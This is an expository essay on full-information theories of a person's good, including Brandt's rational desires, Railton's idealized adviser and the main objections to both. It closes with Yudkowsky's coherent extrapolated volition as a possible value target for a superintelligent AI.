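# Informed Desires, Extrapolated Volition and the Choice of What AI Should Follow

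## What would people want if they were fully informed?

An informed desire is one that a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error. Philosophers have used the idea mainly to explain well-being (also called a person's good), which is how well a life goes for the person living it. The American philosophers Richard Brandt, in 1979, and Peter Railton, in 1986, gave versions that others still discuss. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want under similarly idealized conditions. Informed preferences are now one of several candidates for what AI systems should follow.

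Theorists turn to hypothetical desires because actual ones often rest on ignorance. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood describes someone who craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating the pie would give them exactly what they want but leave them worse off.

This is awkward for desire theories of well-being. In their simplest form, these theories hold that getting what they want is good in itself for a person, and not getting it is bad in itself. "Getting" here means only that the wanted thing happens; the person need not feel satisfied, or even find out. The view took hold among economists in the twentieth century. A. C. Pigou still thought of welfare as states of consciousness and used desires, measured in money, as an indirect gauge of them. Later economists such as John Harsanyi dropped the states of consciousness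 and treated a person's own preferences as the final test of welfare. Many philosophers came to the view instead because they found it hard to believe that anyone could benefit a person by giving her things that don't appeal to her and never will.

Before addressing ignorance, most desire theorists restrict the theory to intrinsic desires, meaning desires for something for its own sake. Suppose a skier wants snow in the mountains only because she has a trip planned. If the snow falls but she has to cancel, getting what she wanted does her no good, since she wanted the snow merely as a means. The restriction also excludes some mistaken desires, such as a patient's desire for a useless medicine, which the patient wants only in order to get well. It doesn't exclude the desire for the pie, because the eater wants the pie for its own sake.

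One response to the pie case is to replace desires with a list of things that are good for people whatever they happen to want, but this loses the link to the person's own concerns that made desire theories attractive. Another is to keep the desires and correct the ignorance behind them. Heathwood calls this the standard solution, though he thinks the original theory already handles the pie case. On the standard solution, what is good for us is what we would want if we knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts. The facts must be non-evaluative because, if they included which things are good for the person, the theory would presuppose what it is meant to explain.

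The idea is older than Brandt. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, considered identifying a person's good with what they would desire if they could perfectly foresee, emotionally as well as intellectually, what having it would be like. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), tied a person's good to the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. Such theories are called full-information accounts, and philosophers still dispute them, as Zhuang (2025) does in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. The phrase "if they knew the facts" doesn't specify which facts, how the person takes them in, or what we then ask, so Brandt and Railton each had to.

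### Brandt's test for rational desires

A fact can show that a belief is false, but a desire is neither true nor false, so it is unclear how facts could be used to criticize one. Brandt proposes an answer in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the proposal is that we criticize a desire by showing what would happen to it if evidence and logic influenced it as much as possible. The proposal also covers aversions. Brandt applies it to intrinsic desires, which are the harder case because it is uncontroversial that facts can change what we want as a means.

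Brandt limits the information to what the science of the person's own day accepts, what publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic, which is far less than omniscience. In a 1972 paper that Shope (1978) quotes in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, Brandt asks for all the knowable facts that would tend to weaken or strengthen the desire. He also has a less demanding standard for people who lack access to such facts. According to Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt calls a choice objectively rational if it draws on all the available relevant information, and subjectively rational if it draws on the beliefs that the person's own evidence supports at the time. Someone with no evidence of their allergy could take the pie and be only subjectively rational.

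People know many things that never affect their desires, so a person must not only have the information but also represent it to themselves repeatedly, in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time. Brandt calls this process "cognitive psychotherapy", though it needs no therapist and rules out much of what real therapists do. According to Sennett, it excludes the prestige of another person, evaluative language, reward or punishment, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. Each of these could introduce someone else's values, and Brandt wants the result to depend only on facts and logic.

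Brandt's reason for expecting reflection to change intrinsic desires comes from the psychology of learning. People come to want many things because they first encountered them alongside something pleasant, and they can unlearn such a desire by attending to the difference between the thing and what accompanied it. Brandt kept this view in a late essay in *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels 1998). He sets aside bodily needs such as thirst, which chemical imbalances determine, and lists defects in other preferences that reflection on facts can correct. For instance, a passing mood may have shaped the preference, a teacher may have suggested it, or the person may have generalized from an abnormal case.

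For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy or if the therapy would produce it, and irrational if it could not survive. He recognizes no third class. Calling a desire rational means only that having it is not irrational, not that everyone ought to have it.

Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes a desire that should fade. An infant associates the taste of condensed milk with being cared for, and as an adult craves it so strongly that they neglect friends and other sources of comfort. If the adult reflects vividly and often on the difference between the milk and the care, the craving should weaken. A love of Christmas carols may have a similar history, since most people who love carols learned to love them along with other childhood pleasures. But Brandt did not want to condemn that love. His criterion is whether repeated reflection would actually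 weaken a desire, and people who reflect on how they came to love carols will presumably still love them.

So whether a desire counts as rational depends on how a particular person would react to reflection, which is not always easy to guess. Brandt expected some drives that grow out of early deprivation to weaken under reflection. Piper doubts this, because a person who wants to be rich because they grew up poor may think about the poverty and feel even more entitled to congratulate themselves. Brandt also accepted that some desires are learned so firmly at an early age that nothing extinguishes them, and that his definition makes these desires rational, which he admitted might surprise readers. For example, a compulsive eater who still craved food after fully absorbing the dangers would have a rational craving.

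Brandt hoped to replace the word "good". He argued that wherever people use "good" to make an identifiable point, they could make the same point without any value word by describing what someone would rationally desire. Psychologists could then, at least in principle, investigate questions about what is good.

### Railton's A and A+

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) credits Brandt's work on rational desire but fears that Brandt would find much of the result "wrong-headed". Railton aims to show that there are facts about value and that they consist of ordinary natural facts. He begins with what is good for a single person and leaves morality for later.

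Railton starts with a person's subjective interests, which are their wants, conscious or unconscious. He compares wants to tastes. Sugar is sweet to me because of what sugar is like, what I am like, and the circumstances in which I taste it. Similarly, I want something because, given what I am like, that kind of thing attracts me in that setting. Railton calls the facts underlying a taste or a want its "reduction basis". These facts are objective, but they don't yet establish what is good for me, because they explain my foolish wants just as well as my sensible ones.

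Railton then idealizes an actual person, A, by giving them unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about their own body and mind, their capacities, circumstances and history, and the relevant laws of nature. The idealized person, A+, also makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. Railton relies only on instrumental rationality, so the idealization does not itself supply better ends, and whatever A+ comes to favor must come from A's own make-up and the facts.

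We then ask what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than simply what A+ wants. The answer is what Railton calls A's *objectified subjective interests*.

His example is Lonnie, a traveler in a foreign country who feels miserable, has an upset stomach, and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which people often cannot detect by introspection. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows that he is dehydrated. He also knows that milk is hard to digest and would make both the stomach and the dehydration worse, whereas plenty of clear fluids would soon make Lonnie feel better and even ease the homesickness. After also considering how distasteful Lonnie would find the fluids, Lonnie-Plus might well want himself to want them instead of milk if he were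 in Lonnie's place. The fluids are good for Lonnie as a means. Zhuang suggests that the corresponding intrinsic good is health, which is in Lonnie's interest for its own sake.

Asking A+ for advice is better than giving A whatever A+ likes, because becoming A+ can change what suits a person, and an adviser can allow for that difference. Railton's example is information. A+ presumably has no desire to learn anything more, since there is nothing left to learn, but it would be absurd to conclude that A has no interest in learning. James Griffin, quoted by Heathwood, made a related point about acquired tastes. Someone who fully appreciated caviar might want it, but giving it to Griffin as he is, with an untrained palate, would not benefit him.

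Railton acknowledges a difficulty with the change from A to A+. A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside their own present desires when imagining life as A, in which case the idealization distorts what we wanted to measure. Railton compares this to how asking people about their preferences tends to change them. He regards it as a reason to be cautious in saying what someone's interests are, but not as a reason to doubt that they have any.

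For Railton, what is good for A depends on the facts that A+ takes into account, not on the wishes of A+ themselves. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of his dehydration, how his body handles milk and water, and the tastes he has and those he could acquire. Railton says that these facts constitute an objective interest of Lonnie's, and that something is non-morally good for a person just in case it would satisfy an objective interest of theirs. The wishes of Lonnie-Plus follow from this interest and can be used to identify it.

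In his analogy from physics, someone who knows all the relevant laws and initial conditions assigns a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. If there is an objective probability of one fifth, it depends on the uranium and the laws of physics, and it explains why the expert picks that number, rather than the other way around.

If interests are facts of this kind, they should have effects, and Railton argues that they do. Tad, another traveler in the same condition, happens to want clear fluids, drinks them, and perks up, while Lonnie remains listless. Both men acted on their wants, but only Tad's wants matched his interests, whether through knowledge or luck. Believing that milk was right for him would not have made Lonnie feel any better.

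Railton expects people with similar constitutions and circumstances to have similar interests, but he does not expect everyone's interests to be alike. A+ might also find several sets of wants equally good for A. Some people may even have a makeup that makes rather unappetizing things good for them. Railton would rather call such things immoral or ugly than deny that they could be part of anyone's good.

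His case for the account also rests on what happens when people doubt their own desires. Someone who wants a thing and wonders whether it is good for them typically suspects that they know too little, or that a few striking features have captivated them. Learning that they would still want themselves to want it if they had full information and thought clearly should ease the worry, and learning the opposite should make it worse. This seems to be how such doubts usually go, and it explains why the verdict of A+ would matter to A even though A has never met anyone so well informed.

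### How the two accounts differ

Brandt and Railton both correct a person's desires with facts, but Railton idealizes the person much further. If someone had a cherry allergy that was unknown to the science of the day, and no available evidence pointed to it, their desire for cherry pie could pass Brandt's test. A+, Railton's fully informed version of that person, would know about the allergy.

Brandt and Railton also differ over whose situation is judged. Brandt asks which desires a person would still have after reflecting, whereas Railton has A+ judge the situation of A, who has not reflected and may never do so. The compulsive eater's craving persists even when the eater knows all the facts, so Brandt has to count it as rational. If A is the eater, A+ could know exactly how persistent the craving is and still wish, for A's sake, that A did not have it. Railton allows that people may continue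 to desire something even when they are convinced that they would be better off not wanting it.

Finally, Brandt and Railton were defining different things. Brandt defined rational desire and offered it as a substitute for "good" in general. This definition does not automatically yield a theory of well-being, and by 1982 Brandt was calling changes in desire over time the fundamental difficulty for any theory that equates well-being with getting what one wants. Railton defined what is good for a particular person and left what is morally right to a later stage of his argument.

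## Do fully informed desires settle what is good for a person?

Brandt and Railton assume that a desire formed with full knowledge of the facts is a better guide to a person's good than one formed in ignorance. That is plausible when someone wants cherry pie without knowing they are allergic to it, but critics doubt that it holds in general. Some argue that information can distort desires, or that nobody could have all the information the theory requires. Others doubt that there is any reason to idealize a person's desires, or point out that well-informed people may still want terrible things.

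### Facts that distort desires

Facts can change what people want without correcting any mistake. Allan Gibbard described two such cases in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Someone who enjoys eating in company might stop wanting to after vividly imagining other people's digestion. An honest civil servant might start taking bribes if he pictured vividly enough what the money would buy. Neither has come to believe anything false. Yet it would be odd to conclude that the diner had been irrational to enjoy eating in company, or that the civil servant had been honest only because he hadn't thought enough about luxuries.

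Brandt seems committed to that conclusion about the diner, because the diner's desire for company would not survive cognitive psychotherapy, Brandt's process of repeated vivid reflection. Piper argues in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that Brandt confuses conditioning, which alters a person's associations, with deliberation. If so, his procedure might separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but not rational desires from irrational ones. The diner's case suggests that it may not reliably identify healthy desires either.

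In a 1988 criticism of Brandt's definition of "good", J. David Velleman raised a problem about vividness. People respond to facts only as represented, and different representations of the same facts can move them differently. For example, a film of an operation might put a patient off having it, while a conversation with former patients might make it attractive, even though both are accurate. Asking for the more vivid one doesn't help, because the film is more vivid about the blood and the conversation about the recovery. If the patient's desire for the operation would survive the conversation but not the film, Brandt's test gives no answer.

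Railton's account works better for the diner. A+, the fully informed version of a person A, may be too disgusted to eat with anyone. But A's good depends on what A+ would want A to want, and A won't be thinking at dinner about what disgusts A+. The civil servant is a harder case, because an A+ dazzled by the money might well want A to take the bribe. Railton could reply that taking it would then be good for the man but still wrong.

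Railton himself worried that informing a person may disturb what we hope to measure. For him, this only makes the person's interests harder to discover, since those interests depend on facts about the person that hold beforehand. Brandt can't give this answer, because he has no standard of rational desire apart from the outcome of reflection. If reflection distorts a desire, his definition counts the distorted desire as rational.

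### Knowing every life from the inside

Full information has to include what living each alternative would be like, or the informed person would be choosing only from descriptions. In the mid-1990s David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb each argued that nobody could know this about every life open to them and still compare those lives.

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) considers several ways to give an idealized person knowledge of the lives they could lead. Gwern outlines the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. The person might learn about a life without living it, but some of what people learn from experience can't be conveyed in a report. The person might instead sample the lives one after another, but then the earlier lives would change what the later ones are like. In Sobel's example, someone who has already sampled many possible first kisses can no longer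 experience one as a person who has never kissed anybody would.

The remaining option is for the person to forget each life before starting the next. This restores the innocence that a first kiss requires, but someone still has to decide between the verdicts made from inside each life, which may conflict. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarizes the difficulty that Sobel and Rosati both raise, which is that to compare the experiences, the judge would have to occupy conflicting points of view at once, and occupying one excludes occupying the other.

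Rosati's version concerns character. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains it by contrasting two choices. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy to imagine because eating licorice doesn't give anyone new tastes. Choosing between a life spent attending to other people's feelings and one spent stubbornly ignoring them is different, because the first cultivates sensibilities that the second stifles, and fully appreciating each life takes a particular sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they lacked the stable personality needed to prefer one to the other.

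Rosati's second argument doesn't depend on the adviser being impossible. She holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. If someone freely points out their friends' faults, their adviser needs empathy to know what this is like for the friends. But if the actual person has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not matter to them, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. Loeb similarly doubted that the motives of such a different being, even its motives on the person's behalf, could bear on the person's good. He also rejected limiting the information to the science of the day, as Brandt does, because what is good for someone would then vary implausibly with the state of science.

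Beaulieu's 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers part of Rosati's case. Rosati had objected that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, although people may hold ideals that conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu counts these ideals among the motivations. A blunt person who wishes to be kinder would then have a reason to listen to an empathetic adviser, but the reply doesn't show that a blunt person without that wish would have one.

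Several writers have also replied to the claim that the adviser is impossible. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems. Gwern objects that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never errs, and reports a similar reply by Anton Tupa, who notes that even our most reliable everyday judgments do not meet that standard. A reader of Gwern's piece adds that a theory need not rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness need not classify every person as bald or not bald.

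These replies help if we want a good estimate of which life is better. They are less useful for defending the view that the informed verdict is what *makes* a life better, because that view needs there to be a verdict to estimate. If some pairs of lives have no verdict, a defender can call those lives incomparable. But if the verdict is missing whenever two lives differ much in character, the theory doesn't settle many of the choices that matter most.

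To avoid relying on a single all-knowing viewpoint, Railton suggests considering how a small change in A's beliefs would change A's desires, then another small change, and adding up the effects. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, since otherwise different routes to full information would produce different desires. The condition seems reasonable for the facts about dehydration that Lonnie, Railton's ailing traveler, was missing. It fails for first kisses, where the order of experiences matters. So the suggestion shows how the account might work for much ordinary information, but it doesn't answer Sobel's objection about experiences that transform later ones.

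Shemmer accepts that the argument from conflicting viewpoints defeats Railton's view as usually stated, but thinks a different reading can escape it. Suppose that A+, the fully informed version of A, undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require, and now wants A to convert too. Converting would be unreasonable from A's point of view, even if A heard that A+ recommended it. Shemmer therefore limits A+ to advice that A could in principle reasonably accept, meaning that A, or someone A has good reason to trust, could see the justification for it. Presumably this avoids Sobel's problem because preferences that A+ acquired from incommunicable experiences no longer count, but Shemmer does not develop that defense. Nor does he endorse the restricted account. He argues that it conflicts with ordinary intuitions about well-being, since some things seem good for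 us even though nobody could justify them to us beforehand.

### Why idealize at all?

Even if someone could solve all these problems and specify a perfectly informed adviser, we could still ask, as David Enoch did in 2005, why a person who believes that desires create value should want to improve the desires first. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out Enoch's argument, which begins with a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order tracks it better. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, we would have no such reason to charge the battery, since whatever the watch showed would be correct.

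Enoch thinks that defenders of informed-desire theories face the same choice. They can say that some things are already good for a person and that informed desires are a reliable sign of which things these are, but then the desires are not what makes them good. Or they can say that desires do make things good, but then it is unclear why the uninformed desires people actually have shouldn't do so too. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that idealizing gives the right verdicts, but replies that many theories could be adjusted to do that and that we still need a reason to prefer this one.

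Sobel, who by then defended the kind of account he had attacked in 1994, offers a reason for idealizing desires that is compatible with desires creating value. A careful test of someone's favorite ice cream might have them cleanse their palate between flavors and vary the order of tasting. These precautions give the taster an accurate idea of what each flavor is like, and the taster's preference then determines the favorite. The test's designer needn't have any view about which flavor ought to win. In the same way, there are already facts about what a marriage or a career would be like, and idealizing informs the person of these facts without presupposing that either is good. If a person wants something only because they misunderstand it, Sobel argues, there is a sense in which they don't want that thing at all, only the thing they imagine.

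I think this would answer Enoch if the forecast were possible. But Sobel says that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't be relied on to forecast the options accurately, so the objection from first kisses applies again. His rationale does have an advantage over requiring all the facts, since it requires only those that affect what an option would be like. Gibbard's diner could safely ignore the other diners' digestion, which has little bearing on what dinner with them is like.

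Enoch concedes that his argument causes no trouble for theorists who set out to revise our ordinary concept of value instead of describing it, and Sobel counts Brandt and Railton among them. Railton can also reply that, on his view, the wishes of the fully informed Lonnie-Plus follow from Lonnie's interests and don't create them. Giving Lonnie-Plus more knowledge is then like charging the watch, because it makes his wishes a more reliable guide to interests Lonnie already has. But Railton must then explain what makes something an interest of Lonnie's without appealing to what Lonnie-Plus would want.

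Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, proposes to do without idealization. Suppose a thirsty person wants to drink from a river, unaware that it is polluted. Drinking would satisfy the desire but make the person sick. On Heathwood's theory, satisfying an actual intrinsic desire is good in itself in proportion to the desire's intensity, frustrating one is bad in the same proportion, and the value of a life is the sum. If the desire to drink has an intensity of 5, and sickness would frustrate other desires with a total intensity of 20, drinking scores 5 − 20 = −15 and staying thirsty scores −5. Drinking is therefore worse overall, and the calculation doesn't depend on what the person would want if they knew about the pollution.

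Critics may object that the theory still counts the drink as good in itself. Heathwood accepts this and asks us to compare two people who both die a few minutes later, before any sickness sets in. The one who drank seems better off than the one who stayed thirsty. He treats other supposed counterexamples much the same way. Someone who skips the dentist to avoid the drill gets what they want now but loses much more later through toothache.

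To account for goods that disappoint, Heathwood adds that getting what you want benefits you only if you still want it when you get it. If an infomercial persuades a sleepless viewer to want a vacuum haircut system, but the viewer no longer wants it once it arrives, getting it did the viewer no good. If the viewer remains pleased with it, Heathwood says it did them some good, however they came to want it.

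As Heathwood later pointed out, this approach doesn't depend on the guess that information would remove the bad desire. This is an advantage because people react to facts unpredictably. But it still isn't easy to discover what is good for a person. To know whether drinking is better overall, we have to predict which desires the person will have and how many of them will be frustrated. We need information about the river to make that prediction, even though it isn't part of the definition of what is good for the person.

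### Informed people who want cruel or pointless things

None of this guarantees that people's informed desires will be decent or worthwhile. John Rawls imagined a gifted person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. A defender of idealization might hope that nobody who vividly understood the alternatives would go on counting grass or torturing kittens, but Heathwood sees no reason why information must always extinguish such desires. He reports a suspicion that theorists who expect it to are tacitly adding a step that removes desires for things that aren't good to get. That step would require a standard of goodness independent of desire.

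Railton concedes that immoral or ugly things could be part of someone's good. He can do so because he separates what is good for a person from what is morally right. His discussion of Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it benefits him, relies on a similar separation. The knave can recognize that his conduct is unjust and still ask why he should care. For Railton, the conduct is unjust whether or not the knave has a reason to care.

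This answer works well for cruelty because it explains why we condemn a torturer without having to show that torturing is bad for the torturer. It doesn't help with the grass counter, who wrongs nobody. There we are uneasy about whether the counter's own life is going well, which is what the theory is supposed to determine. A defender can only insist that the life is good for that unusual person, though Heathwood thinks it helps to remember that we may still criticize it on aesthetic grounds.

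A person's fully informed self might also be cruel to their actual self. Heathwood imagines such an adviser, who finds the actual person's ignorance and poor taste pathetic and wishes that person ill. Shemmer describes an adviser who wants a life of leisure for himself and hard work for his uninformed counterpart. We would conclude that the adviser was perverse, not that hard work was good for the counterpart. The natural fix is to require that the adviser be benevolent. But being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, so defining a person's good by what a benevolent adviser wants is circular. Unlike the worry about disturbing desires, this is a fault in the definition, so better measurement wouldn't remove it.

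### The dispute in 2025

Zhuang combines several of these problems in an objection to Railton. David is miserable in a foreign country and thinks of turning on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose listening to music is good for David in itself. Zhuang asks how we could tell that a fully informed David would want the actual David to go to the festival, and finds a problem with each of three answers.

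One answer is that only the idealized David could tell. Zhuang argues that the account then rests on an unexplained personal desire and threatens to become circular. A second answer is that David is already a fan of music. His good then depends on his present state of mind, which Zhuang takes to conflict with Railton's claim that facts about value are independent of what people think. This answer also leaves out people who have never heard music but would love it. The third answer is that David *would* become a fan if he were fully informed. But the actual David may feel nothing for music, and Zhuang doubts that he has any reason to go just because an imaginary fan would be enthusiastic.

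The three answers are not equally damaging. Even if outsiders can't tell what the idealized David would want, there may still be a fact about it, and the definition need not be circular. Railton needs David's good to be independent of David's *opinions* about his good, not of his whole psychology, and a liking for music is not an opinion of that kind. The third answer is more troubling because it revives Rosati's demand that a person's good connect with what that person cares about. Railton can reply that the idealized David would take account of David's present indifference and might not want him to go to the festival. But if David could come to love music by going, we must ask again whether a love he doesn't yet have should count. Zhuang concludes only that the current version of the account doesn't explain how natural facts give a person reasons.

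Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, published in *Philosophy of Science*, defends a theory based on informed preferences without requiring full information. He distinguishes people's actual preferences from informed preferences, which they are able to form with accurate information and careful judgment, and from "ideal" preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He regards the ideal version as untenable and lists the objections of Loeb, Rosati and Sobel among those directed specifically at it. Informed preferences may rest on incomplete information and may even be partly inconsistent, so nobody would need to sample every possible life to form them. Norlin had already noted thirty years earlier that Rosati might accept an account based on all that a person is capable of knowing.

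This retreat makes the theory much easier to apply, but the theory now needs a standard for how much information is enough. Fumagalli says that the standard may justifiably vary with the person and the choice. Critics reply that nobody can set it without making assumptions about value. That would matter a great deal for a theory meant to explain value in other terms, as Brandt's and Railton's were, but it matters less to an economist who wants a reasonable way of judging whether a policy has made people better off.

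Informed preferences also share a weakness with Brandt's test. Someone with an undetectable cherry allergy may carefully form a preference for cherry pie and be worse off for eating it. Fumagalli could answer this case as Heathwood answers the polluted river case. Fumagalli cites Heathwood's defense of actual desires in passing, but says that most philosophers and welfare economists still find the criticisms of actual-preference theories serious.

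## How would an AI act on humanity's extrapolated volition?

An economist who misjudges people's informed preferences can usually correct the mistake later. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) wanted to use such preferences where a mistake might be permanent. He asked what people should have a superintelligence do, meaning an AI so much more capable than humans that its goals would shape the whole future.

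Yudkowsky argues against the obvious approach of programming an AI with some good moral principles. He says human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI that followed ten principles would ignore everything else people care about. It might keep them from harm but take away their liberty, for example. The programmers could also be wrong about the principles. He later gave the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle.

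Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI work out what people would want under better conditions and act on the wishes they would share. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

### Fred and the diamond

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating Fred's volition means using a model of his mind to work out what an improved version of him would want.

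The improved Fred in this case is almost identical to the actual one. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want a superintelligence to run. Fred would need years of education to answer, and might come to reject much of what he now believes. Still, some of his present wishes bear on the question. For example, he wouldn't want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

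CEV is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were the people we wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together. The boxes illustrate knowing more. To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see and prefer a simpler way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. He extends this condition to include thinking better.

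To illustrate the condition of being more the person one wishes to be, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped, but a look inside Fred's mind shows that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky doesn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. Railton's account has no such condition, since A+ doesn't become the person A wishes to be.

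Yudkowsky includes the condition about growing up together because people form their values in company. The AI should also predict how people would influence one another, including the social pressures that make them kinder, rather than extrapolate the person you would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell.

He also wants the extrapolation to respect people's wishes about the extrapolation itself. Before asking what Fred wants done, the AI would ask whether Fred wants a particular desire to count.

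Yudkowsky names three quantities that limit how far the AI can trust the result, though he calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has spread.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. You have a muddled volition if you would reject the banana on getting it but complain if you didn't get it.
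- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. You would readily agree with a short-distance volition once you heard the explanation, while a medium-distance one would take long education and argument. A long-distance volition would be incomprehensible to you.

### Combining people's wishes

The AI then has to combine billions of volitions. Yudkowsky wants it to give agreement more weight when people feel strongly or have settled views, and opposition less weight when it is muddled, rather than take a simple majority vote. He says a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference held by 60%.

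Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing people's wishes, but invented numbers can illustrate how it might work. Suppose each group's score is its size times the strength of its wish, from 0 to 10, times the clarity of that wish, from 0 to 1. If sixty out of 100 people have a wish of strength 2 and clarity 0.5, they score 60 × 2 × 0.5 = 60. If ten others oppose them with a wish of strength 8 and clarity 1, they score 10 × 8 × 1 = 80. The AI would therefore not do what the sixty want. It wouldn't necessarily do what the ten want either, because Yudkowsky thinks it should be easier to block an agreement than to create one.

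The AI needs less agreement among people's extrapolated volitions to prevent something than to bring something about, because ruling out one narrow possibility leaves people more choices than steering them toward one. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the volitions are too chaotic to support any conclusion, the AI should shut down safely or ask a programmer.

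Yudkowsky is quoted on LessWrong, a discussion site he founded, as saying that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of extrapolated volition and keep acceptable options open elsewhere. He adds that the word doesn't imply that anyone's extrapolated volition will be coherent. In a later article, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, while disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

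### A starting procedure

Yudkowsky offers CEV as an initial dynamic, meaning the first procedure the AI would use, which it could later replace. If extrapolated humanity would prefer a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all, that should replace CEV. The programmers therefore need only a starting procedure good enough to lead to a better one.

When Yudkowsky wrote "This essay is already obsolete!" in his essay on CEV, his complaint was that it had mixed up describing CEV as a starting procedure with describing it as a world to live in. The correction affects the rules for combining wishes. Yudkowsky feared that a procedure requiring compromise on everything could never agree to drop the requirement, so he reclassified those rules as features of a world to live in. They could stay in the starting procedure only if they didn't make it too hard to change. Some readers have reported that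 he considered CEV itself obsolete almost as soon as he published it. He did add that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005, but the Arbital article still defends it.

Because the procedure must be replaceable, he also starts from everyone together instead of giving each individual their own wish. A collective procedure could replace itself with an individual one. He thinks the reverse is impossible, because no individual volition could rewrite the rules for how all of them interact, so the programmers' mistakes in those rules would last forever. He also worries that an AI extrapolating an infant's volition in isolation might turn the infant into something other than an adult human, because a six-month-old's mind contains no aim of becoming one.

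Yudkowsky suggested that before the AI acts, a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded, could look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This was a compromise between running the procedure unchecked, which could be disastrous if it had a hidden flaw, and letting the programmers edit the result, which would allow their prejudices back in. He expected any good future to contain something that would horrify us, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800, including abolitionists who were disgusted by interracial marriage. He was not sure that a judge would be necessary, but he held that until the AI is irrevocably in motion, the programmers may switch it off but not steer it.

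On Arbital, Yudkowsky presents CEV as a goal for people who are already extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target. He advises giving a first superintelligence a limited task instead. Objections that CEV is too hard to build today therefore don't count against his current proposal, though objections to the goal itself still do.

### Disagreement and the power of the majority

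People's extrapolated volitions might not agree. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in his sense, and says that the AI must not force an answer. He is hopeful partly because many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. He also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other pull in opposite directions, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. The cancelling works best between enemies of roughly equal strength, because a small group's hatred won't offset much of a large group's.

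If the first attempt at CEV finds no agreement, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try another reasonable definition of what people want, up to about three in all. With more attempts, they might just be picking the answer they liked. On Arbital he adds that a method is probably bad if it finds no agreement even against being turned into paperclips. That seems right, but people who agree on avoiding extreme harms can still disagree about most of what a superintelligence could do for them, and the more they disagree, the less it would do under CEV.

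Agreement can also be dangerous. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80% of extrapolated humanity would be selfish, and would let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. The majority might also vote to exclude everyone else from the procedure. He calls this "a real possibility" but still refuses to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic. He argues that an AI can learn which rights are inalienable only from people, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He guesses that extrapolated humanity would adopt its own bill of rights, but if it didn't, the only protection would be the Last Judge.

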